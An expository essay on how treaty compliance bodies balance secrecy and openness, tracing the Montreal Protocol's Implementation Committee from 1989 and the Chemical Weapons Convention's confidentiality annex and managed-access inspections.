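# Confidentiality and transparency in treaty compliance committees

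## What a compliance committee can open or close

A compliance committee is a standing body that the members of a treaty, called its parties, set up to examine whether each of them is meeting its obligations and to recommend or impose a response when one is not. Most parties are states, though the European Union often joins in its own right. The first compliance committee in environmental law belonged to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Non-Compliance Mechanisms or International Courts* (Voigt and Foster, 2024) lists later committees under treaties on climate change, hazardous waste, mercury, wildlife trade and shared rivers, and similar mechanisms in trade, finance and disarmament.

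The United Nations' *Matrix on the terms of reference* (2025) lists an Implementation and Compliance Committee among the bodies planned under the new agreement on marine life in the high seas. Preparatory talks in 2026 ended without agreed terms of reference for those bodies, according to IISD's *Progress Mixed as Countries Chart Course for BBNJ Agreement COP1*.

Every compliance committee needs information that somebody would rather keep private. A government may have to hand over a chemical company's production figures, or admit that its customs service cannot stop smuggling. Other governments and the people the treaty protects have reasons to want the same information made public. Each treaty's negotiators therefore have to decide what must be visible for a committee to be trusted and what may stay secret.

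### Why a committee is not a court

A court case between states normally starts when one sues another over an injury, and it ends in a binding judgment. This process suits environmental treaties poorly. A country that keeps making ozone-destroying chemicals harms every other country a little. Handl (1997), in *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations*, explains that the traditional law of state responsibility centers on a state that suffered direct damage, and so may leave nobody able to complain on behalf of all. Penalties may also fail to address the cause of a breach, because they don't give a government the capacity to carry out a treaty. Fitzmaurice (2024), in *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy*, notes that governments often break these treaties because they lack that capacity.

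Foster and Voigt (2024) explain in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* that nobody has to start a lawsuit to use a compliance committee, that the procedure is not meant as a contest between two sides, and that punitive sanctions are rare. Most committees only make recommendations, and the meeting of the parties, the assembly of all treaty members, makes the final decision. The committee under the Paris Agreement on climate change is an exception because it adopts its own decisions, though it cannot impose penalties. The wildlife trade convention does allow sanctions, and a country that breaks it can lose trading rights.

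In a chapter of *Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Treves, Pineschi and colleagues, 2009), Massimiliano Montini classifies the whole process as administrative rather than judicial. He still wants fair treatment for the party concerned (the state, or the European Union, whose compliance is under examination).

This cooperative purpose creates some of the pressure to meet in private. A government that admits a failure in order to get help may speak less freely in front of journalists and rivals. Handl wants as much transparency as possible "without endangering the non-confrontational nature of the procedure", but the two aims sometimes conflict.

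### From filing to decision

A case begins with a filing. Another party may complain, or the party concerned may make a self-submission, reporting that it cannot or will not be able to comply. Under many treaties the secretariat, the permanent staff who run the treaty's daily business, can also refer a case. A few treaties accept complaints from members of the public, called communications. The secretariat sends the filing to the party concerned and gives it time to reply. Under the ozone treaty, the party has three months, or longer if the circumstances require it.

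The committee then gathers evidence. It has the party's reply and periodic reports, and it may also have expert reviews, data from other parties or documents from campaign groups. Some committees can visit the country if its government invites them. Montini argues that fairness requires letting the party concerned answer whatever others submit, a principle French lawyers call the *principe du contradictoire*.

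At the hearing, the party concerned speaks to the committee and answers questions. The complainant, whether a state or a member of the public, may or may not be present. Some drafters gave priority to keeping the process non-confrontational, so they excluded complaining states unless both the committee and the party concerned agree to admit them.

In the deliberations that follow, the members discuss among themselves what to conclude. Treaty texts sometimes also call the hearing "deliberations", so a rule that admits a party to "deliberations" may still require its delegates to leave before anyone drafts a recommendation. Montini compared seven treaties, two of which had only draft procedures at the time, and reported in Treves and colleagues that all seven excluded both sides from the session that adopts the report. A member who represents a state involved in the case must abstain.

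The committee's findings are its written conclusion, with reasons, on whether the party has complied. Some committees first send a draft to the party concerned, and sometimes to the complainant, and take account of their comments. If the members cannot agree, some rules require the report to include all their views. The findings then usually go to the meeting of the parties, whose options range from offering practical help, to issuing a formal caution, to suspending the party's treaty rights.

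A treaty can set different access rules for each of these stages and for each audience. Under the ozone treaty, for example, Handl found that anyone could ask for the committee's report but only parties could ask for the information behind it. The table gives the usual position across environmental committees, with "Varies" where treaties differ.

| Stage | Committee members | Party concerned | Other parties | Complainant | Public |
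|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes | Varies |
| Evidence | Yes | Usually | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Hearing | Yes | Yes | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Deliberations | Yes, unless conflicted | No | No | No | No |
| Draft findings | Yes | Usually | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Final findings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Decision by the meeting of the parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |

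Committees with a plain "yes" in the column still differ in who their members are. On some, members represent governments, so officials of those governments can see any file open to the committee. On others, members serve as individual experts, so a state can show them a document without, at least in principle, showing it to a rival government.

Defaults also matter because they determine who has to ask for an exception, even when two rules could produce the same hearing. One treaty may make hearings public unless the committee decides otherwise, while another may make them private unless the party concerned consents to an audience. Montini found that several treaties had no explicit rule on the subject, which often left the committee's chair to decide case by case. A committee can also limit disclosure without refusing it, by releasing a summary, a redacted copy, or the full document some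 years later.

### Four reasons for secrecy

People may ask a committee to keep something secret to protect commercial value, national security, the safety of a person who gave information, or candour in discussion.

Commercial value is the most familiar reason for confidentiality. In a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to disclose its shipyards' input costs, saying that competitors would profit from them. Carnegie and Carson, who recount the case in *Secrets in Global Governance*, add that the European Union could not tell whether the danger was real or whether South Korea was hiding evidence against itself. Any rule that accepts such claims on trust raises the same doubt. Drafters can limit these claims in advance. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals, for example, provides that information on human health and safety and the environment is never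 confidential.

National security secrets often concern how a state found something out. If a state discloses a satellite photograph of an undeclared weapons plant, the plant's owners learn that someone is watching and can move or hide the work. The United States gave the Soviet Union this kind of warning in 1962, when it publicised its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba. Carnegie and Carson quote an internal American memorandum from 1963, which concluded that the Soviets would now know which mistakes to avoid.

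The third reason is to protect informants. An engineer who tells a committee about illegal production at her factory may lose her job or go to prison if her government learns she was the source.

Confidentiality may help committee members speak candidly among themselves. A member who privately disbelieves a minister's explanation may say so more gently, or not at all, if the minister is going to read the transcript. Montini gives a different reason for closing the session that adopts the report, namely impartiality, and Handl worries that outside observers would politicise the proceedings. Impartiality requires interested parties to leave the room while the members decide, but it gives no obvious reason to withhold the minutes afterwards. Candour, if it is a good reason at all, is a reason to withhold them from everybody, perhaps for years.

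A rule that works for one of these reasons can fail badly for another. Suppose a treaty lets the committee and the party concerned read everything, gives the public only industry-wide totals, and releases the full figures after ten years. That would suit most company data, since old figures are of little use to a competitor. But it would put the engineer in danger, because the party concerned is the reader she needs protection from, and she may still be at risk after ten years. Removing her name may not protect her either, if only three people in the factory could have known what she reported.

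The right rule for intelligence depends on whose secret it is. If the party concerned wants to protect its own military site, it already knows the facts, and they need to be kept from the other parties. If another state has photographed that site, the photographs need to be kept from the party concerned, and even a bare conclusion may reveal to it that the site was under observation. Neither rule protects candour, because a committee can remove every company name and photograph from its minutes and still expose a member's frank remark.

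Hiding evidence from the party concerned also conflicts with its right to answer that evidence. Company data seldom raise this problem, since the party has usually supplied the figures itself. The conflict is hard to avoid when the evidence comes from informants or foreign intelligence. The committee must then either rely on evidence that the accused government cannot rebut or set aside what may be its best evidence.

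Carnegie and Carson propose a partial solution. They want some international organisations, which scholars usually praise for spreading information, to take in sensitive material, check it, and publish only the conclusion. A state could remove the sensitive details itself and publish the rest, but those details are often what would prove the claim, and everyone knows the state has a stake in the outcome. An impartial body that has read the original material can vouch for the claim.

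A system for storing confidential information does not have to be perfectly secure. An official at one organisation said its members expected a few governments with a record of cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but the systems still kept most others out. However, states choose which secrets to share, so the best-informed states gain influence over which violations come to light, and everyone else has to trust conclusions based on evidence they cannot read.

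### Perceived and justified legitimacy

Trust of that kind can mean perceived or justified legitimacy. A body has perceived legitimacy when people or governments believe it has the right to exercise its authority. It has justified legitimacy when it does have that right by a moral or political standard, whatever people believe. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call the first sense sociological and the second normative.

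Researchers can test whether openness makes a committee seem more legitimate, but only argument can settle whether the committee deserves to be seen that way. A committee that hides its mistakes well may be trusted more than it deserves, and a careful one may get no credit because nobody can see how careful it is.

Buchanan and Keohane link justified legitimacy to openness because outsiders can rarely judge directly whether an international institution is doing its job. Outsiders can find out much more easily whether it answers requests for information. If it persistently withholds what they need to judge it, Buchanan and Keohane presume that it is illegitimate. They do not think that publishing documents is enough. The information must be affordable and organised so that people can understand it, and it must reach those who can hold the institution to account and who care enough to use it.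 Officials must also give public reasons for their more consequential policies.

The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, whom Fitzmaurice cites, considers transparency and public participation fairly weak sources of legitimacy, because they let people address officials without giving them any part in the decision. Fitzmaurice nonetheless gives both a pivotal role in compliance procedures, especially newer ones that offer assistance rather than punishment. For very harsh and binding measures, she suggests that only a treaty amendment might be enough, which would require fresh consent from the states.

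Buchanan and Keohane had in mind institutions as large as the World Trade Organization, and their test applies to an institution as a whole. In a single compliance case, it still seems to matter more for some cells of the table than for others. Outsiders who can read a committee's rules of procedure and its reasoned findings can largely check whether it followed those rules and whether its reasoning is coherent, even if the factory-level figures stay closed, but they can check neither if the findings are secret too.

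## Closed meetings and confidential data in the ozone regime, from 1989

The governments that adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 agreed to cut their production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals, but did not settle what would happen to a party that missed its targets. The United States had proposed an elaborate procedure late in the talks, but some European delegates suspected it was a tactic to clutter the agenda. Victor (1996) recounts in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the negotiators lacked the time and consensus to work out a procedure, so they left the details for later.

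### Designing the committee

At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties asked a group of legal experts to draft a procedure. The group had no model to copy. After a brainstorming session, its chair, Patrick Széll of the United Kingdom, drew up a list of elements, most of which were kept in the final text. In June 1990 the parties adopted an interim version with an Implementation Committee of five states. Some parties, led by Norway, wanted a tougher procedure, so the experts resumed drafting while the new committee began to meet.

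The committee first met in Nairobi in December 1990, and its report was restricted. Some of the legal experts objected when they met in Geneva the following April. The committee's chair, Carola Björklund of Norway, replied that the sensitive issues and confidential data seemed to justify some restriction. She also accepted that the parties needed to know what the committee was doing, and she asked the experts for guidance. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which provides the treaty's secretariat, recorded the exchange in its *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1991).

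Björklund's two reasons call for different remedies. An editor can cut confidential figures from a report and publish the rest, but if the subject itself is sensitive, little may be left to publish. The experts seem to have been arguing about what other governments could read, and the minutes record no one asking for public access. Even so, the final procedure the parties adopted in Copenhagen in 1992 made the report available to anyone who asked for it. Victor found that every report after the first was distributed without restriction, and that the first contained little anyway.

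Norway did not get the strong procedure it wanted. By then the United States had become less keen on one. It was arguing with other governments about the new Multilateral Fund, which, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), covers developing countries' extra costs of carrying out the treaty. American officials did not want a committee that could find their country in breach over its payments. Several developing countries were also wary because they doubted that they could meet the treaty's targets. The committee grew to ten states, but it could only discuss a case, recommend a response and make the facts public. Because publicity was one of its few tools, its preference for private meetings is more surprising than it would be in a body that could impose penalties.

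### Who may attend and who may read

None of the procedure's sixteen paragraphs, set out in UNEP's *Annex IV*, closes the committee's meetings. Paragraph 10 gives a party the right to take part when it complains about another party or is the subject of a complaint. On a literal reading, a party that reports its own failure has no such right and attends by invitation. Paragraph 11 follows the usual practice of barring the parties involved from helping to draft or adopt the recommendation.

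The paragraphs do not mention anyone else, so the committee could have admitted observers, but it chose to admit only those it invited. According to the introduction to UNEP's *Primer for Members* (2024), a guide for new committee members, the committee still relies to a considerable extent on custom and precedent in its work. By custom, it has admitted many officials. Since 1992 it has invited staff of the Multilateral Fund and of the agencies that carry out the Fund's projects, including the World Bank. It also once heard from Armenia, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan before any of them had joined the treaty.

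The report, however, is public under paragraph 16, the source of the distinction Handl described between the open report and the supporting information available only to parties. The report must not contain anything the committee received in confidence, which paragraph 15 requires members and any party involved in the deliberations to protect. A party that asks for the supporting information also receives the confidential parts, but must keep them confidential. A government can therefore read a firm's confidential figures even if its own companies compete with that firm. In 1996 Victor could not tell whether governments trusted this arrangement, because nobody had yet tested it.

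### The refusal of June 1995

In June 1995 an environmental group became the first non-governmental organisation to ask, informally, to attend a committee meeting. According to Victor, who learned of the episode from background interviews, the request was refused because delegates might discuss confidential or sensitive information and might be less frank with the group present.

The first reason covers only part of a meeting. The committee could have asked observers to leave when it reached confidential figures, much as it asks parties to leave when it drafts recommendations about them. The second reason covers the whole meeting, and it must have mattered more. Whether it applies also depends on who is observing, since the committee talked in front of World Bank staff without apparent difficulty. Drafting the procedure had not required the same privacy. A non-governmental body, the International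 Council of Environmental Law, had sat in on the legal experts' meeting in 1991.

The refusal may have made little difference at the time. Victor found no sign that environmental groups were following the committee's public reports closely. Campaigners were active on ozone in countries such as Germany and the United States, where the committee had no significant cases, but largely inactive in Russia and Ukraine, where it had difficult ones. None had passed concerns to the secretariat or to a sympathetic member, though they could have. The early years therefore provide little evidence of what public reports can achieve when people follow them closely.

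The committee still meets in private. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee* (2026) lists the ten member states, one invited party and staff of the United Nations and the World Bank as attending the July 2026 meeting in Bangkok, with no campaign groups. The invited party was Israel, which had reported its excess use of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants that the treaty is phasing out. Its delegates attended only for their presentation. The committee under the Aarhus Convention, by contrast, has held its hearings in public since 2002.

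A reader of the 2026 report can still follow the discussion closely. The report records Israel's consumption, Israel's explanation that hospitals and the armed forces depended on old cooling systems, and the questions that followed. It attributes most questions to "a member of the Committee", without naming a country. This protects frank speech to some extent, because a government can press another hard without being named in print, although the delegates in the room know who spoke.

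### Production figures

Each party must report how much of every controlled chemical it produces, imports and exports. If only one company in a country makes a certain refrigerant, the national production figure is that company's output, and a rival could use it to judge the company's market share or spare capacity.

The parties dealt with this problem in 1989, before the committee existed. Their decision I/11 forbids the secretariat to disclose confidential data except to parties that promise in writing to keep them secret. According to Victor, nearly all governments classified as confidential almost all their production data on the main CFCs, then common in refrigerators, and halons, used in fire extinguishers.

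The secretariat responded by publishing national totals for groups of chemicals. It weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much damage a tonne of it does to the ozone layer, and adds the results. If a country makes 1,000 tonnes of a chemical with a weight of 1 and 500 tonnes of another with a weight of 0.8, the published figure is 1,400. Making 600 tonnes of the first and 1,000 of the second would give the same figure, so a competitor cannot work out the mix from the total. Anyone can still check the total against most of the treaty's limits, because those limits also apply to weighted groups.

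Grouping does not always hide much. Carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform were each in a group alone, so anyone who knows the substance's ozone-depletion weight can work out its tonnage from the group total. Where grouping hides the detail, outsiders have to trust a party's arithmetic. Victor found that the secretariat checked whether incoming figures looked reasonable, but neither it nor any party had formally challenged their accuracy, even though many observers privately doubted Russia's figures. He still judged missing data a much more serious problem than secret data.

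The public gets less information about HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories create as a by-product of making another refrigerant. In October 2023 a secretariat official told the committee that, without further guidance, standard practice was not to publish these emissions by country, by substance or by facility. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2023) says that some parties had worried about confidentiality. The worry has some basis, because a factory's by-product emissions could help a competitor estimate its output. But the public can use a country's total for a group of CFCs to check whether it met its limit, and cannot use a figure covering many countries to find out whose factories are releasing HFC-23. The objections of some parties have in effect set the rule for all of them, at least until the parties instruct the secretariat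 otherwise.

Countries do not always provide data, even when promised confidentiality. In 2025 Somalia asked to raise its recorded consumption of HFCs, the refrigerant family that includes HFC-23, by 172 per cent for 2022. That year counts towards its baseline, the past consumption used to calculate a country's limit under the treaty, so a higher figure would raise Somalia's limit. The committee wanted proof and instructed Somalia to send any confidential documents under decision I/11. The instruction appears in UNEP's public list of recommendations.

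In July 2026 Somalia replied that security clearance and commercial confidentiality were still delaying the documents. The country's intelligence agency monitors imports of certain chemicals and keeps the records. UNEP reports that secretariat staff had explained how the committee protects confidential data, but they could not make the agency release its files. The committee repeated its request and did not approve the higher figure. This approach is a useful safeguard against false claims of secrecy because a party gains nothing by withholding evidence, but it is just as hard on an honest party that cannot get its own documents released.

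### When a party's name appears

The committee's working papers are less open than its reports. United Nations documents with an R in their number have restricted distribution. At the October 2023 meeting and again in July 2026, the committee's restricted papers included the secretariat's notes on individual cases, its list of compliance issues and the information that parties had submitted.

The 2023 report names nine parties that had not yet sent their annual data, including Belgium, Spain and North Korea. It does not name the parties whose figures suggested they had produced or consumed too much. One of these had yet to explain its figures for two substances, and the secretariat was still discussing another's use of methyl bromide, a pesticide. Parties are named once their cases reach a recommendation, as North Korea and Kazakhstan were at that meeting.

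It makes sense to treat the two groups differently because anyone can see that a report is missing, while an apparent excess often has an innocent explanation. In July 2025 the secretariat told the committee that most of the cases left open in 2024 had turned out to involve permitted uses, such as laboratory work or the treatment of goods in quarantine. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee* (2025) gives only numbers for the rest, with two possible breaches for 2023 and eight for 2024.

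Even waiting for a recommendation does not prevent every mistake. In 2025 the parties formally declared Zambia in breach of its HFC limit. The following March, Zambia explained that it had counted some refrigerants twice, once as mixtures and again as their ingredients. Its corrected figures were within the limit, and the committee closed the case. Longer private questioning might have spared Zambia the declaration, but the prospect of a declaration may also have made its officials recheck their records.

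Parties that are merely late in reporting data get a last chance to keep their names out of the formal decision. In October 2024 the committee listed seven parties with missing data and sent the meeting of the parties a draft decision. According to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee* (2024), the draft let the secretariat remove any party whose data arrived before the vote. The adopted decision named six of the seven for missing their annual reports. It left out Tajikistan, presumably because its data had arrived, but the committee's public report still names it.

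The custom of keeping open queries anonymous may be weakening. The July 2026 report names Argentina, Congo, Mali, Mongolia and the Solomon Islands as parties that still had to explain apparent excesses in their 2025 figures. The secretariat planned to contact them again and, if that failed, to bring their cases to the next meeting. The report gives no reason for naming them, and one report is not enough to show whether the committee has adopted a new practice.

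### Privacy and money as explanations

In 1994, a third of parties had not reported their data for 1992. By July 2026, every party had reported its annual data for every year up to 2023. Defenders of closed meetings can cite this record, but the committee has always met in private, so there are no open meetings to compare. Over the same years, the Multilateral Fund also paid developing countries to measure and replace their chemicals. The best available test is to look at cases where meetings stayed closed but funding changed.

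Most of these cases come from Victor's study. He examined the reports of the committee's first 12 meetings, held between 1990 and 1995. He sorted each discussion by hand, separating missing data from other topics and general discussion from discussion of particular countries, and then counted the lines. General discussion of missing data took up the most space, while attention to particular countries grew from 1993. The count covers only what the committee chose to report. To judge the committee's influence, Victor interviewed officials and traced what individual governments did.

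In 1993 and 1994 the committee issued 16 invitations to parties that had persistently failed to report data, inviting Iran and Syria in both years. In four cases, by Victor's count, the party did not cooperate. In eight, it brought data with it or had sent them shortly before. Victor thinks the deadline and the embarrassment of being questioned led some governments to report sooner. The questioning took place in private, but the committee had named late reporters in its public reports since April 1992, so these cases cannot show whether the private questioning or the public naming mattered.

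Money had a clearer effect. The Fund paid for consultants and surveys, and by the time Victor wrote, every developing country with a long-standing Fund programme had reported its baseline data. He concluded that these programmes influenced developing countries far more than the committee did. In 1994 the parties agreed to cut off funding to countries that failed to report baseline data after receiving help.

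Mauritania was the first country to face this threat, in 1995, when the committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled it to Fund money and a slower timetable. Mauritania sent its data within days, just before the meeting of the parties was due to adopt the decision. It had resisted earlier requests, so the threat probably explains the change. But this is a single case, and Mauritania faced having its failure exposed to the other parties as well as losing funds.

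The difference between baseline and annual data supports the same conclusion. The threat to funding applied only to baseline data. In 1995, 15 parties were more than two years late in reporting baseline data for the main CFCs and halons, while about half of all parties had not reported their annual data for 1993. Both kinds of data went to the same secretariat under the same confidentiality rules. The comparison is imperfect, because parties have to report a baseline only once and the committee had paid little attention to annual reports. Still, confidentiality alone was not enough to get many parties to report their annual data.

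The strongest evidence for privacy is that governments reported their own problems. Victor found that the affected party itself had raised every case he studied that concerned limits on ozone-depleting chemicals rather than missing data. A government might well have kept quiet if campaigners and journalists had been listening. General evidence on confidential self-reporting, discussed later, helps in judging how likely that is.

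But the most important of these governments also needed money. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland announced that they could not meet the coming deadlines. They wanted to take their request for a five-year grace period straight to the meeting of the parties, a much larger forum, but others redirected them to the committee. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that was to pay for the work, wanted the committee to approve the Russian, Belarusian and Ukrainian plans before it financed more projects. Russia had ignored repeated requests for even estimated data, and it supplied full baseline figures only when the committee made them a condition of approving its plan.

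The committee did help these countries by never putting contributions to the Multilateral Fund on its agenda. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed about half of the $119 million in unpaid contributions, and Victor suggests that scrutiny of the debt might have deterred them from voluntarily disclosing their other failures. A committee could keep a subject off its agenda even with observers in the room.

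Recent cases also suggest that a private hearing achieves little when a government lacks money or interest. Mali told the committee that it had first reported its HFC baseline without a survey because it could not afford one. North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the parties suspended HCFC trade with it, the first time they had used such a measure. North Korean officials blame United Nations sanctions, which ended the technical and financial help they had expected. This explanation is self-serving, and North Korea did keep within its planned limits in 2020 and 2022. But the explanation is consistent with the view that assistance matters more than privacy.

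San Marino is not eligible for the Fund's help. It should have reported a licensing system for HFCs by July 2021, and in late 2025 the committee invited it to explain the delay at the next meeting. UNEP records no reply to that invitation or to the secretariat's reminder, although the official who receives the messages also submits San Marino's data every year.

Some parties that were late in reporting their data needed neither money nor a private hearing. Belgium, Croatia, Portugal and Spain were on the public list of October 2023 because their data for 2022 were overdue. A year later UNEP reported that every party's data for 2022 had arrived. A reminder and a public list may be enough when a government already has the numbers, though some of these four might have reported without either.

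## Protecting industrial and military secrets in weapons inspections, from 1993

The ozone committee relies on the information governments send it. When Somalia's intelligence agency withheld import records, the treaty's secretariat could not send anyone to inspect them. The governments that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997, wanted stronger checks. They gave international inspectors the right to enter chemical plants and military bases, because ordinary chemical plants use many of the ingredients and much of the equipment that a weapons programme needs, and a military base can hide a stockpile.

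An inspector checking a plant for nerve agent production may also learn what the plant makes, how it makes it and for which customers. The convention addresses this risk with secrecy rules far longer than any in the ozone treaty. They bind the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections and is based in The Hague. The OPCW has no compliance committee like the ozone treaty's. Its inspectors work for a secretariat, which answers to an Executive Council of member states and to the Conference, the convention's meeting of the parties.

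### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had faced the same problem for decades. Under a system known as safeguards, its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991), written while the chemical treaty was still a draft, treats these safeguards as the first of several precedents.

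Under the model agreement that the IAEA has used with most countries since the early 1970s, the agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Staff may see information about a country only if their safeguards duties require it. The Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, may receive specific information about a country only as far as the agency's work requires. The agency may publish summaries of the nuclear material under its control if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

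Other member states have no general right to a country's safeguards data, but they do receive the agency's restricted reports to its board on problem cases such as Iran. The public officially gets an annual statement of general conclusions. The chemical weapons treaty gives ordinary member states a stronger claim to information.

### Who may read what at the OPCW

The basic rules are in OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, or Confidentiality Annex, which is part of the treaty. It starts by limiting what the organisation collects. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need, and they may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to chemical weapons. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant can be kept locked up there. Where possible, the secretariat must store its files in a form that does not identify the plant.

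Information becomes confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's director-general judges that releasing it could cause damage. It then receives one of three labels defined in the current *Policy on Confidentiality* (OPCW, 2017).

| Label | Harm if disclosed | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Some harm to the convention, a state, a firm or a person | General reports on inspections, routine confidential letters |
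| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Reports on individual inspections, unpublished details of production processes |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, process diagrams, customer lists with quantities sold |

The labels determine how carefully people must handle a document, and who may read it is a separate decision. If a state marks its annual declaration Highly Protected, every other party, including its rivals, will still receive it, because the annex entitles all parties to the data they need to be sure that the others are complying.

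Everyone else has to show a need to know, and rank alone entitles no one on the staff or in the governing bodies to see a confidential file. The secretariat logs each time a staff member opens one, and access to Highly Protected material requires written permission case by case. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before any employee is cleared to see confidential information about its territory.

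The director-general may release general information to the public about how the convention is working, but may publish information about a particular state only if it is unclassified and the state has agreed. Releasing a document requires a separate decision even after its label has been removed. Material that never had a label also stays inside the organisation by default. The secretariat now marks all such material "OPCW Official", according to Melono (2024) in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*.

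A document's classification lasts indefinitely unless the state that supplied it sets a time limit, and only that state can agree to lower the classification. This seems more protection than most ageing commercial data needs. The policy does tell states not to use confidentiality to conceal a violation. Other governments can enforce that rule to some extent because they see the declarations, but journalists and campaign groups have almost no way to tell whether a state is breaking it.

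### Staff duties and the disputes commission

OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids them indefinitely from disclosing confidential information after they leave. The director-general can discipline current staff and can bar former staff from future jobs or take away some of their financial entitlements. If a serious breach causes damage, the director-general can also waive the offender's immunity so that a national court can try the case.

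If a state alleges a breach, the director-general must investigate. The full report goes to those directly involved, including the accused employee and the state that complained. Any other party can ask for a version without the confidential details. This is sensible, because a leak inquiry could otherwise spread the leaked information further.

A state that is still dissatisfied can turn to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. The commission has 20 members, four from each of five world regions, who serve as individuals. It first tries to mediate. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can impose a binding decision only if the dispute is between two states and both have agreed to one.

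The commission also had to be independent of the organisation whose leaks it might judge. The commission warned in an early report, published by the OPCW, that using the secretariat's lawyers as its registry, the office that handles case files, could look like a conflict of interest. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, a separate body in The Hague, has served as the registry under an agreement signed in 1998.

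OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had asked the commission to resolve a dispute since its creation in 1997. In 2024 its members were still practising on invented cases, and staff from the arbitration court helped for the first time. The lack of cases may mean that states trust the system, that they settle their complaints quietly, or that the commission offers them too little. Under the annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, so a company cannot expect compensation from it if an inspector leaks the company's process.

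### Managed access, step by step

At plants that the OPCW inspects regularly, a written agreement can settle in advance which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read and where confidential papers stay. The harder case is a challenge inspection, in which one party accuses another and sends inspectors to a site of its choosing, perhaps an undeclared military base. The procedure in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has to stop the accused state from hiding a weapon without letting the accuser use the inspection to gather secrets. It therefore uses managed access, which means inspection under negotiated limits.

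The accusing state describes its concern and marks the site's boundary on a diagram. The inspection team may not include nationals of either state. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. If it objects to the boundary, it can propose a wider one that encloses all of the original area.

At an undeclared site, the host has up to 36 hours after the inspection team lands to bring it to the boundary. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on where the boundary runs, so access inside must begin no later than 108 hours after landing. Counting the advance notice, a government could have five days to clean up the site. While they wait at the boundary, inspectors can photograph and log vehicles leaving the site, inspect some of them, and take air and soil samples. But they may not search people or private cars on the way out, so a determined host could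 still remove papers or small items.

Before the team goes in, the host gives a briefing and points out what it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors draw up a plan, and the two sides negotiate over each place and activity. The host may clear papers from desks, log off computers and drape covers over equipment. It may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a particular area.

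Random selection protects secrets because the host doesn't have to open every building, and it deters cheating because the host cannot predict which buildings the inspectors will enter. If one of 20 similar buildings contains a weapons laboratory and the inspectors choose five, they have a one in four chance of finding it. Those odds are poor, but they improve quickly if the evidence is spread across several buildings. With laboratories in four of the 20, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 72 per cent.

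The host can also restrict the analysis of samples so that the instruments show only whether a chemical on the convention's lists, or a breakdown product of one, is present. A company can then prove that it is not making nerve agent without revealing what it does make. But a laboratory restricted in this way cannot report an unlisted weapon. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, were not covered by the lists until new entries took effect in June 2020.

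If the host refuses full access, such as by covering a machine or closing a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the object or space has nothing to do with the alleged violation. It might lift part of the cover, or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may protect national security and respect its own constitution's limits on searches, but it may not use either to conceal a breach. This duty is weaker than a rule of adverse inference, which would count withheld evidence against the host. Inspectors can report that they couldn't answer their question because a room was locked, but no rule requires them to assume a violation.

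The challenge inspection can last 84 hours unless both sides extend it, a limit that the American export-control agency, BIS, repeats in its rules for US companies. Under the OPCW's policy, inspectors give the host copies of the material they have gathered, and the host can stop anything it regards as confidential from leaving the site if it has not received a copy. The policy treats even dust on clothing as possible information, so inspectors may have to change clothes, clean their instruments or leave parts behind. But the host cannot veto the findings. If the team still considers a fact relevant after full consultation, it includes that fact in the preliminary report.

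No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the complete procedure has never been tested against a hostile host. It has been influential mainly for its design. In a working paper for a 2010 nuclear conference, the UK government (2010) applied managed access to the dismantling of nuclear warheads, where inspectors would have to work near some of the most sensitive objects a state owns. Some proposals for an AI treaty also include challenge inspections, although Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

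### Does secrecy bring intelligence in?

Managed access protects a state's secrets about itself. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson also study secrets that one state holds about another. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but they kept it secret.

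Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. It arises only when a state would gain something from exposing the violation but would also lose something, because others will change their behaviour once they learn what the state knows. A state with nothing to gain will stay silent. If the target cannot react, perhaps because it lacks the money to move its programme underground, the state loses little by publishing.

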